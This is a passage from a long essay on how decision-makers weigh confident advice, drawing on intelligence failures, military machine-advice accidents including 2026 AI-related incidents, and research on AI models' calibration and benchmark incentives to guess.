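Finally, leaders may already have decided. If the estimate influenced nobody in the White House, its confident tone can't have misled anyone there. The commission could not test this because it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. There are some hints that leaders did not depend on the intelligence. The Independent reported that the British government began considering military action in March 2002, when, according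 to Butler, the intelligence was "insufficiently robust" to show that Iraq was breaking UN resolutions. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* describes a later Senate finding that some of the Bush administration's inaccurate statements did not come from the agencies' judgments.

All three explanations could be true of different people. The Senate asked for the estimate, and some senators may well have relied on it even if the president did not. Powell also relied on the intelligence, but he questioned it for days, as a careful decision-maker should. He lacked the facts he needed to tell good claims from bad, and being more sceptical of people's apparent certainty would not have given him those facts.

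### Israel, October 1973

Confident advice supported going to war in the Iraqi case, but in Israel in 1973 it supported waiting. After Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, the government appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, to find out why the attack had surprised Israel.

The commission's first report, in April 1974, put much of the blame on a fixed assumption in military intelligence that Israelis came to call "the Conception". Under this assumption, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Egypt did not yet have the aircraft, so analysts thought the troops massing along the Suez Canal were on an exercise. The day before the attack, military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low. Its head, Eli Zeira, had also promised to give enough warning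 to call up the reserves, on whom Israel's defence depended. Ministers and generals put off full mobilisation until the morning of the attack.

In the spring of 1973, Zeira had judged war unlikely when others feared it, and no war came. That must have made him look like a better forecaster than his critics, but it was weak evidence that he was, because someone who always predicts peace will be right in most months.

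The word "low" also didn't show whether war was likely enough to justify calling up the reserves, which was what ministers most needed to know. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack without the reserves in place would do 50 times as much harm as a needless call-up. If calling them up would prevent that harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of war is above 2%. A 1% chance and a 15% chance are both low, but only the first would justify waiting. The ministers' error may therefore have been to treat a low chance as no chance, which can happen however confident an advisor sounds.

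They also had few other sources of advice, because military intelligence was the only body producing national estimates. The commission recommended giving other departments the means to challenge those estimates. A decision-maker with only one advisor can't compare that advisor's confidence with anyone else's.

### The bin Laden estimates

In spring 2011, the CIA believed that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but President Obama's advisors gave him very different estimates of the chance. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put it as high as 95%, and most others at about 80%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. A "Red Team" instructed to argue against the evidence went as low as 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that the numbers "disguised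 uncertainty", and reportedly concluded that the odds were about 50/50. A week after the raid on the compound, he called it "a 55-45 situation" on television (WUSF, 2014).

Friedman and Zeckhauser think he should have combined the estimates. If one urn has 40% red marbles and another has 80%, and you draw from one without knowing which is which, your chance of drawing red is 60%, the same as with a single urn that you know to be 60% red. Disagreement about a probability therefore doesn't make it unknowable. The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, well above 50%. The Red Team's 40% probably deserved less weight because its task was to be sceptical, and the average without it is 78%.

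Averaging works only if the advisors have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises her estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40%. If the two discoveries are independent evidence, the right estimate is about 84%, higher than either analyst's, because neither has taken account of the other's discovery. For Abbottabad, Morell said that everyone was looking at the same intelligence, so an average was reasonable.

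Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, disputes their reading that Obama concluded the odds were 50/50, and stresses that the president had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was in the compound. If "50/50" just meant "we don't know", it was not a mistaken average. But Obama still had to act or wait, and acting made sense only if the chance was high enough. If a raid was worth the risk at anything above 40%, then 50% and 69% led to the same decision.

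The spread of estimates might seem to say something about whether to wait for more intelligence, but Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend giving leaders that information directly. They suggest that analysts should state one probability and then explain how far it might move. Here are simplified versions of their three scenarios, all starting from 70%:

| Scenario | Where the estimate might stand in a month |
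|---|---|
| Nothing left to learn | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely |
| Small changes | 5% chance of 0%; 75% chance of 80%; 20% chance of 50% |
| Decisive news possible | 15% chance of 0%; 35% chance of 100%; 50% chance of 70% |

In each row, the possible future estimates must average 70%, because an analyst who expected the figure to rise should raise it now. If a raid is worthwhile whenever the estimate is above 40%, waiting gains nothing in the first scenario, since no result would change the decision. In the third, waiting has a 15% chance of preventing a raid on the wrong house, which Obama would have to weigh against the risk of bin Laden noticing the surveillance and leaving.

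This case counts somewhat against the popular claim that leaders under pressure defer to the surest advisor. Obama faced a dangerous decision, and the advisor closest to the evidence was almost certain, yet Obama ended up nearer to the doubters. He ordered the raid, but that doesn't show he deferred to the surest advisor, because he may have thought it worthwhile at 50%. This is only one case, and his advisors disagreed openly in front of him, whereas Powell's advisors and the Israeli ministers' advisors did not.

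### Fixing the meaning of words

*Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay by Sherman Kent, describes how officials who had approved the same intelligence estimate disagreed about what it meant. In 1951 Kent was helping to run the CIA's estimates office, which had written that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds the office had in mind. Kent answered 65 to 35 in favour, which jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

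Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that assigned numbers to a few phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant about 75%, and "chances about even" meant 50%. Analysts were to use "possible" for events to which they could not attach odds, and never to strengthen it with words like "serious". Kent's opponents, whom he called the "poets", thought that this precision was false and that many readers would miss it anyway. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* gave them some support. People broadly agreed about what "probable" and its equivalents meant but disagreed about many other expressions.

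In its later introduction to Kent's essay, the CIA concedes that his efforts "did not prevail". Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, examined 50 words in key judgments from the 1950s to the 2000s and found that analysts used "will" most often. Some of those uses may have been "will probably", so the count doesn't show how often analysts claimed certainty.

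Kent also described how leaders made it hard for analysts to admit ignorance. If analysts said an estimate was impossible, the leader might ask what they were paid for, or threaten to consult someone who knew less. This pressure doesn't push analysts toward a particular answer, but it discourages abstention, which is when an advisor declines to answer because it is not sure enough.

The Iraq estimate helped bring Kent's idea back. According to the National Intelligence University, its authors had used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, Congress required reviewers to check whether analysts express uncertainty properly, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. In the current version, the ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the office that oversees US intelligence tells analysts to express likelihood in one of two sets of terms:

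| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Readers still need to know which scale is being used, because a 90% chance is "very likely" on this scale but was "almost certain" on Kent's chart. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that words for small chances are especially imprecise. Someone who hears only that a disaster is "remote" can't tell whether the odds are one in a hundred or one in a million. An analyst could give the number instead, and researchers have since run experiments with officials to test whether that helps.

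The directive also separates likelihood from analytic confidence, meaning how solid the basis for an estimate is. Suppose a forecaster gives the flood manager a 30% chance that the river will top the embankment. Analytic confidence in that figure is high if it comes from complete gauge readings and a well-tested model, but low if the upstream gauge has failed and the forecaster is relying on memories of similar storms. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse "high confidence" with "very likely".

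Friedman and Zeckhauser would say that low analytic confidence should affect the manager's decision mainly if better information is coming. If an engineer will have the gauge working in ten minutes, it may be better to wait. If nobody can repair it tonight, she should act on the 30% estimate whether analytic confidence is high or low.

If the directive had been in force in 2002, analysts might have written: "Iraq very likely has biological weapons. Our confidence in this judgment is low because it depends mainly on one man, whom we have not been able to question." That would have warned leaders much better than "high confidence" did. But the analysts believed Curveball, so they might have followed the new rules and still reported high confidence. The directive's requirement to describe the quality of sources would probably have helped more, because it would have shown readers how few there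 were. British assessments have carried a similar description since the Butler review, in a front-page box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a chapter of the later Chilcot inquiry's report.

### Judging advice only when it fails

Official inquiries, like accident files, mostly cover failures. If analysts call 200 events "almost certain" and 194 of them happen, the analysts are well calibrated, but inquiries will examine the six that didn't happen. To measure how often decision-makers were right to trust the analysts, someone would have to score a large sample of estimates, including the successful ones. This is easier when analysts state probabilities.

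Investigators also know the outcome, and the Silberman-Robb commission called hindsight an "occupational hazard". Now that everyone knows the source Curveball lied, his hangover before a meeting with a US official looks like an obvious warning, but an honest source could also have been hungover.

The inquiries are even weaker evidence about stress. The CIA's ombudsman thought the Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure than any others in the agency's history, but this was pressure to produce a lot of work quickly, and it was on the advisors rather than the decision-makers. Nobody measured how anxious Bush, Blair or the Israeli ministers were, or compared them with leaders making similar decisions calmly. The run-up to the Iraq war also lasted months, so it is a poor test of what frightened people do when they have twenty minutes to decide.

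Learning from one failure can help cause the next. Before the 1991 Gulf War, US analysts badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. Determined not to be fooled again, they treated the lack of evidence in 2002 as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. Michael Morell, who was the CIA's deputy director in 2011, had taken part in the 2002 debate, and it made him wary of drawing conclusions from partial evidence. In 2011 he put the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 60%, well below what most of his colleagues thought, and bin Laden turned out to be there.

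## Accidents and near misses involving machine advice

Soldiers in experiments have mostly resisted machine advice, so the belief that people under fire trust machines too much comes largely from accidents. But in one of the deadliest of these accidents, the crew was wrong even though the machine was right.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and can guide missiles to them. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly, identifying the aircraft as civilian and showing it climbing. The crew instead reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack.

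The crew was under extreme stress. The ship was already fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. But the warnings could have misled a calm crew too, because they made an attack seem likely. Suppose they raised the chance that an approaching aircraft was hostile from 1% to 20%, and an airliner is ten times as likely as an attacker to show up as civilian. An officer who took the civilian identification into account should then have put the chance of an attack at about 2%, while one who overlooked it would have stayed at 20%. The warnings explain the crew's initial suspicion but not why it missed the evidence that should have removed most of that suspicion, and stress is a plausible reason for that.

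Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the case as harm from a bias against automation. The Navy did train Aegis crews to rely on people more than on the system. Even in 1991, it warned in a manual that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. It told crews that if time was short and the correct reply didn't come back, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

A sailor who misreads a rising altitude as a falling one hasn't rejected the machine's advice, because he thinks he is passing it on. The three researchers say the crew did not seem to recognise the information, which fits a misreading at least as well as distrust. Anyone who relied on the spoken reports was misplacing their trust in shipmates who had got it wrong, while the ship's own system had the right information. A spoken report can also sound urgent, whereas a radar reading looks the same whether it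 is reliable or doubtful. That may have made the mistaken reports more persuasive, but the researchers don't describe how sure the crew members sounded.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system does much the same job as Aegis, but its crews made the opposite mistake and trusted the system when it was wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing three people.

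The Patriot missile system can classify what its radar detects as, for example, friend, unknown or hostile. In automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it, while in semi-automatic mode a person has to order the shot. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a crew member still approved the shot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found a series of failures, "some human and some machine", and criticised the displays, software and operating rules as badly suited to the mission. Army guidance made automatic mode the default, partly because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. Critics said training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews another reason to trust it.

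This is good evidence that the crews relied on the machine without questioning it, but not that fear made them do so. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system before they reached Iraq, and they might have approved the same shots in a drill.

A label such as "hostile" also doesn't show a crew how likely it is to be right, which depends on what else is in the sky. Suppose a system recognises every enemy missile but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If ten friendly aircraft fly past for every enemy missile, a "missile" label is right 99% of the time. If 4,000 fly past for every missile, there are four false alarms for each correct label, so the label is right only 20% of the time. A crew that learned to trust the label in the first setting would have no warning that it was much less reliable in the second.

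Even if a missile label has only a 20% chance of being correct, firing might be the right choice for a crew with no time to check. If a missile would kill 20 people and a friendly aircraft carries two, firing saves four lives on average and takes 1.6. The commanders who chose the default mode and designed the drills were much better placed than the crews to prevent the accidents, because they had months to think about false alarms.

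The Army and Navy used similar machines but taught their crews nearly opposite habits, which suggests that training shapes crews' reliance on machines at least as much as the technology does. However, neither habit prevented a disaster, and the comparison is based on a handful of accidents in different wars.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also describe people who over-trusted machines when they had nothing to fear. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote that he had become so comfortable with Autopilot that he kept missing exits while absorbed in emails and calls. In Britain, faulty accounting software led the Post Office to wrongly prosecute 736 sub-postmasters, even though there was substantial evidence against the software and the people who believed it had far more time to reconsider than a missile crew.

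A later friendly-fire incident, in Kuwait, shows the risk of blaming a machine before the cause is clear. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, most observers blamed a Patriot missile operated by Kuwait, but anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. If a fighter fired the shot, the incident may provide no evidence about Patriot's classifications.

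### The Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed in September that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it. Their story, for CNN, relies on four anonymous sources. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, give the order of events:

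1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of what it was carrying.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out through military channels.
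4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
5. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's error and called the operation off.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, which chatbot the analyst had used, or whether that chatbot was commercial or built for the government. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based command where the intelligence originated, responded to CNN's requests for comment.

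Newspapers and politicians have repeated the story widely, but they all rely on the same four people, so the repetition doesn't confirm it. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, describes a letter in which three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate. It notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures. Details have also changed in the retelling. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering AI's role, but in the passage of CNN's story reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials discovered it when they examined the analyst's work.

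If CNN's account is right, the analyst is the only person known to have trusted a chatbot. The people who prepared to board the ship trusted what looked like an ordinary report from their own side, much as senior Israeli leaders received intelligence with no indication of how it had been produced. Automation bias may describe what the analyst did, but what followed looks more like the misplaced trust in colleagues aboard the Vincennes.

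It isn't clear that stress caused the analyst's mistake. It happened during a war, but no one has reported what deadline the analyst faced or how the analyst felt. The error was caught when armed people were about to board a foreign ship, which is when we would expect the least checking if the popular claim were true. This counts slightly against the claim, although the check may have been a routine review, and the officials who did it may not have been in danger.

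### How a format can signal confidence

The chatbot's original answer isn't public, so we can't tell how certain it sounded to the analyst. It might have flatly identified nuclear components, or it might have offered them as one possibility among several. The finished report looked like any other piece of intelligence, and Schuler suggests that this familiar format made the flawed analysis look conventional to the people who received it. This is his interpretation, but it is plausible.

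A standard intelligence report has a set layout, impersonal wording and the name of an official body. Experienced readers know that such reports normally come from analysts who compare their sources and reviewers who question the conclusions, so the format can make a finding seem reliable even though no one has claimed to be sure of it. The usual test of calibration can't expose this problem, because there is no stated confidence to compare with the outcome.

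Some of this trust in the format used to be justified because a proper report took effort to write. Suppose someone has checked half of all findings, and people write up 90% of the checked findings and 10% of the unchecked ones as standard reports. A reader who sees a standard report can then be 90% sure that someone checked the finding. If people use AI to turn every finding into a standard report within a minute, the figure drops to 50%. The reports look the same as before, so a reader who learned to trust them over many years will probably keep trusting them just as much.

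A report's format can also remove doubts that an advisor expressed. If a chatbot answers that a manifest "could be consistent with" nuclear components, someone filling in a prominent line for the main finding may write that the ship is carrying them. Officials similarly dropped "we assess" from the Iraq estimate in 2002. There is no public evidence on whether this happened to the report about the ship.

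The alarming content may have mattered more than the format. A handwritten note about nuclear components bound for a war zone might also have led to aircraft being launched. Researchers could separate the effects of content and format by giving officers the same finding in three formats (a chatbot's answer, an informal note and a standard report) and comparing how often they ask for the evidence before acting.

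Existing rules on expressing uncertainty may not solve this problem. American analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, but an AI model can write a convincing paragraph about source quality whether or not anyone has assessed the sources. It would have been more useful to state plainly that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that no one had confirmed the identification. But such labels may also lead officers to ignore correct AI findings. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying information from AI.

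### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. Accounts of the death toll vary. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths in total. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 123 children died.

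Most of what is known about the cause comes from leaks. According to a senators' statement on Capitol Releases, Pentagon officials reportedly concluded in a preliminary investigation that an American Tomahawk missile had hit the school. The site had once been a naval facility. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter from July cites press reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed as early as 2019 that it seemed to have become a school. But the remark went into a digital tool that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. According to CNN's sources, cited by Air Force Times, US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Investigators reportedly submitted their findings in April, but in July the senators were still asking for them and for a concrete plan to prevent another such strike.

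AI's role is much less clear. According to NBC News, the lawmakers who wrote to the Pentagon in March asked whether the Maven Smart System had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified this. Maven is software that helps the US military identify and select targets. A Pentagon official replied that the incident was under investigation. Particle News' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", while insisting that humans approved the strike. Neither answer shows whether any AI system selected the school.

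According to Air Force Times, The Washington Post reported that targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and helped the US hit more than 1,000 targets. That is about one target every 86 seconds, which would leave almost no time for checking if planners were also choosing targets at that rate. But they may have chosen some targets earlier. In March, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked whether the school was among the "preselected" strikes for the first day, as early reports suggested. If it was, planners could have checked it well before the war, and they had had six years to act on the analyst's remark.

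Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame, not AI. In September, however, the three senators cited public reports of an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated data. In an October letter, two House Democrats mentioned the possibility of "faulty advice of an AI chatbot", according to Wilkinson. Maven's software is different from a chatbot, and neither letter offers new evidence that either system chose the school. Some of the people who blame humans may want to protect a programme they helped to build or run.

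The two explanations are compatible. Software may have proposed the school because people had failed to update a database, and officers may then have approved it because the database still listed a military site. Checking the proposal against that database would have shown a match but added no new information. This is the problem of correlated errors on a larger scale, and a second officer or AI system would not have solved it without a separate source, such as recent satellite images.

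Precise coordinates can make a target look more certain than it is. They may locate a building to within a few metres, but they don't show what people use it for. An officer who reviews a precise location beside an official description has little reason to suspect that the description is years out of date.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he also said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. If it takes an hour to compare a target with recent images, 25 people could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. That is a small number of people for a military at war, but it needs to have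 people who know how to do the job.

Connecting the analysts' tool to the targeting database would address the failure that investigators reportedly found, whether or not AI selected the target. AI might even help, since a program that searched analysts' remarks for mentions of each site on a target list could have alerted someone to the 2019 remark.

### What accident files leave out

None of these cases shows how often people rightly followed a machine's advice or caught its mistakes. Imagine two military commands that each act on five false AI-assisted reports in a year:

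| | Command A | Command B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted reports | 10,000 | 200 |
| False reports | 100 | 10 |
| False reports caught | 95 | 5 |
| False reports acted on | 5 | 5 |
| True reports ignored | 990 of 9,900 | 2 of 190 |

Commands A and B have five accidents each, but officers in Command A already catch 95% of the false reports, while those in Command B catch only half. Command A's officers also ignore a tenth of the true reports. More scepticism would probably help Command B, but Command A may need better discernment or even a little more trust. An investigator who looked only at accidents might recommend more scepticism for both.

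Ignored advice is especially hard to find in accident files. If a commander disregards a correct warning about a ship and its cargo arrives unnoticed, there may be nothing to investigate. The Vincennes is an exception because missing the correct information had such terrible consequences.

The public hears mostly about the dramatic near misses, which are only some of the mistakes that people catch. An analyst who notices at her desk that a chatbot has misread a manifest will probably correct it without reporting it. The Chinese ship became news because the error got so far. Publicly known near misses therefore make it look as if people catch errors later and less reliably than they usually do.

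The number of incidents can also rise because people use AI more, even as they get better at handling it, as with Shereshevsky's hypothetical AI that generates 50 targets a day. Under a January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to give leading AI models to three million military and civilian personnel, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Good records would make it possible to calculate actual rates. Wilkinson reports that the US National Archives tells agencies to keep records of AI use and its results when they rely on them for decisions, but agencies decide when that applies. To measure reliance, they would also need to record what the person thought before seeing the advice, what the person did afterward, and whether the person's first view or the advice turned out to be right. In the ship case, even a saved copy of the analyst's conversation would help, because it would show whether the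 chatbot had expressed doubts that were missing from the final report.

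## Tests of how AI models state confidence and answer distressed users

A record of which answers an AI model hedged is useful only if the hedged answers are wrong more often than the others. A chatbot that hedged every answer would have given the analyst no more warning about the Chinese ship than one that hedged none. Researchers have measured how well models' stated confidence tracks their accuracy, and a few have begun to check whether a user's distress changes the answer.

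### Four ways to read a model's confidence

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability. If someone asks whether an embankment will hold and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, researchers can treat that as its confidence. Companies often keep these probabilities private, so users usually have to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, or judge from wording such as "probably".

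A model's stated confidence can conflict with other measures of its confidence, and those measures can be more informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Measures based on token probabilities were substantially better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contained well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that their stated confidence followed an almost unrelated pattern. Steering the stated figure towards the internal information greatly reduced the calibration error.

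Checking whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly can miss errors, because a model that has learned a false claim may repeat it every time. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), most models' hedges are also poorly calibrated unless someone prompts or trains the models to hedge well.

### Calculating calibration error

Researchers usually summarise calibration as expected calibration error. They group a model's answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

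expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Here is an imaginary model that answered 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap (points) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 5 (50%) | 5 | 0.5 |
| 65% | 10 | 6 (60%) | 5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 20 | 13 (65%) | 10 | 2 |
| 85% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 15 | 3 |
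| 95% | 40 | 30 (75%) | 20 | 8 |

The last column adds up to 14 percentage points. More than half comes from the answers the model was most confident in. People are also least likely to check those answers, if they behave like the participants who could pay for feedback on their advisor.

A low calibration error doesn't show that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as with the advisor who was "77% sure" of every forecast. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about AI models. The model in the table could reduce its calibration error to zero by stating 68%, its overall accuracy, all 100 times. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. The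 model in the table scores 0.235, and one that always stated 68% would score 0.218. Replacing each figure in the first column with the share correct would lower the model's score to 0.212. The model's confidence did contain some information, but overstatement raised the score more than that information lowered it.

### Measurements on recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage with each answer. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or careful arithmetic, and others asked for a particular word from a well-known book. A quarter asked about things the models could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One human volunteer took the same test, with internet access and a minute per question.

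| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guesses, each stated as 25% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Flash-Lite stated a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80% for nearly all its answers. It did worse than Google's previous generation of models, so a newer model isn't always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories.

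Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer had nearly the same Brier score, but that score depends on accuracy as well as on how well each judged their own answers. Gemini got 82.7% right and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated that percentage as their confidence in every answer, they would have scored 0.143 and 0.208. Varying their confidence improved the scores, lowering Gemini's by a little over a quarter and the volunteer's by half. The volunteer was wrong more often but seems to have been better at judging which answers were likely to be wrong. One person is a poor basis for comparing humans with machines, but the figures show why a good Brier score doesn't guarantee that a model is less confident in the answers it gets wrong.

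*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how AI models express likelihood and certainty in words instead of percentages. Nine models received simulated estimates of the risk of events such as a catastrophic flood, and had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. GPT-5.4's likelihood phrases were within about 8 percentage points of experts' usage on average, while most of the other models did much worse.

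All nine models did badly at describing certainty, which is close to what intelligence agencies call analytic confidence. They mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", however widely the estimates varied. This part of the test may have been too strict. For an event with a probability near 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged only from just under 2 to about 7 percentage points, and a sensible person might use "somewhat certain" across that whole range.

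Models also use some everyday medical terms loosely. Nicholas Jackson and Jessica Ancker of Vanderbilt put 800 patient-style prompts to four commercial models. When the models gave a number for "rare", it averaged up to 4% of people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI misrepresents medical risk terms*. For drug labels, the European Commission defines "rare" as up to 1 in 1,000, as quoted in Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026). A patient who asked a model what "rare" meant could therefore overestimate the risk by a factor of 40.

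### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students in an exam. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a student who is 10% sure expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from leaving a blank, so guessing is always the better choice. The researchers examined ten popular tests of AI models and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at best.

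A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To put that threshold at 75%, L has to be 0.75 / 0.25, or three points per wrong answer. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.)

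In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give results for two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns apply different penalties to those results:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
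| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

By the usual measure of accuracy, o4-mini looks better, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower because it declined to answer some questions it could have got right.

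The researchers then told four stronger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how they would score the answers. With a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. This means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. Most of the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough.

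One procedure reduced wrong answers by having a model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% of all questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. That is better for someone whom a wrong answer could hurt, but it would lower the model's score on a test that counts only right answers.

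These results show that common tests favour guessing, but not how much of models' overconfidence comes from developers chasing high scores. Another possible cause is training on people's ratings of answers, since raters often prefer confident, fluent ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). If so, the confidence heuristic could shape a model before any frightened user consults it. But in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model for calibration turned most of its errors into low-confidence errors without making it less accurate.

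OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that confident falsehoods aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is unsure. Abstaining works better for questions with a settled answer, such as what a ship is carrying, than for forecasts. A model that declined to answer below 75% confidence would not report a 30% chance of flooding, even though that might be high enough to justify evacuating the neighbourhood.

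### Whether distress changes the answer

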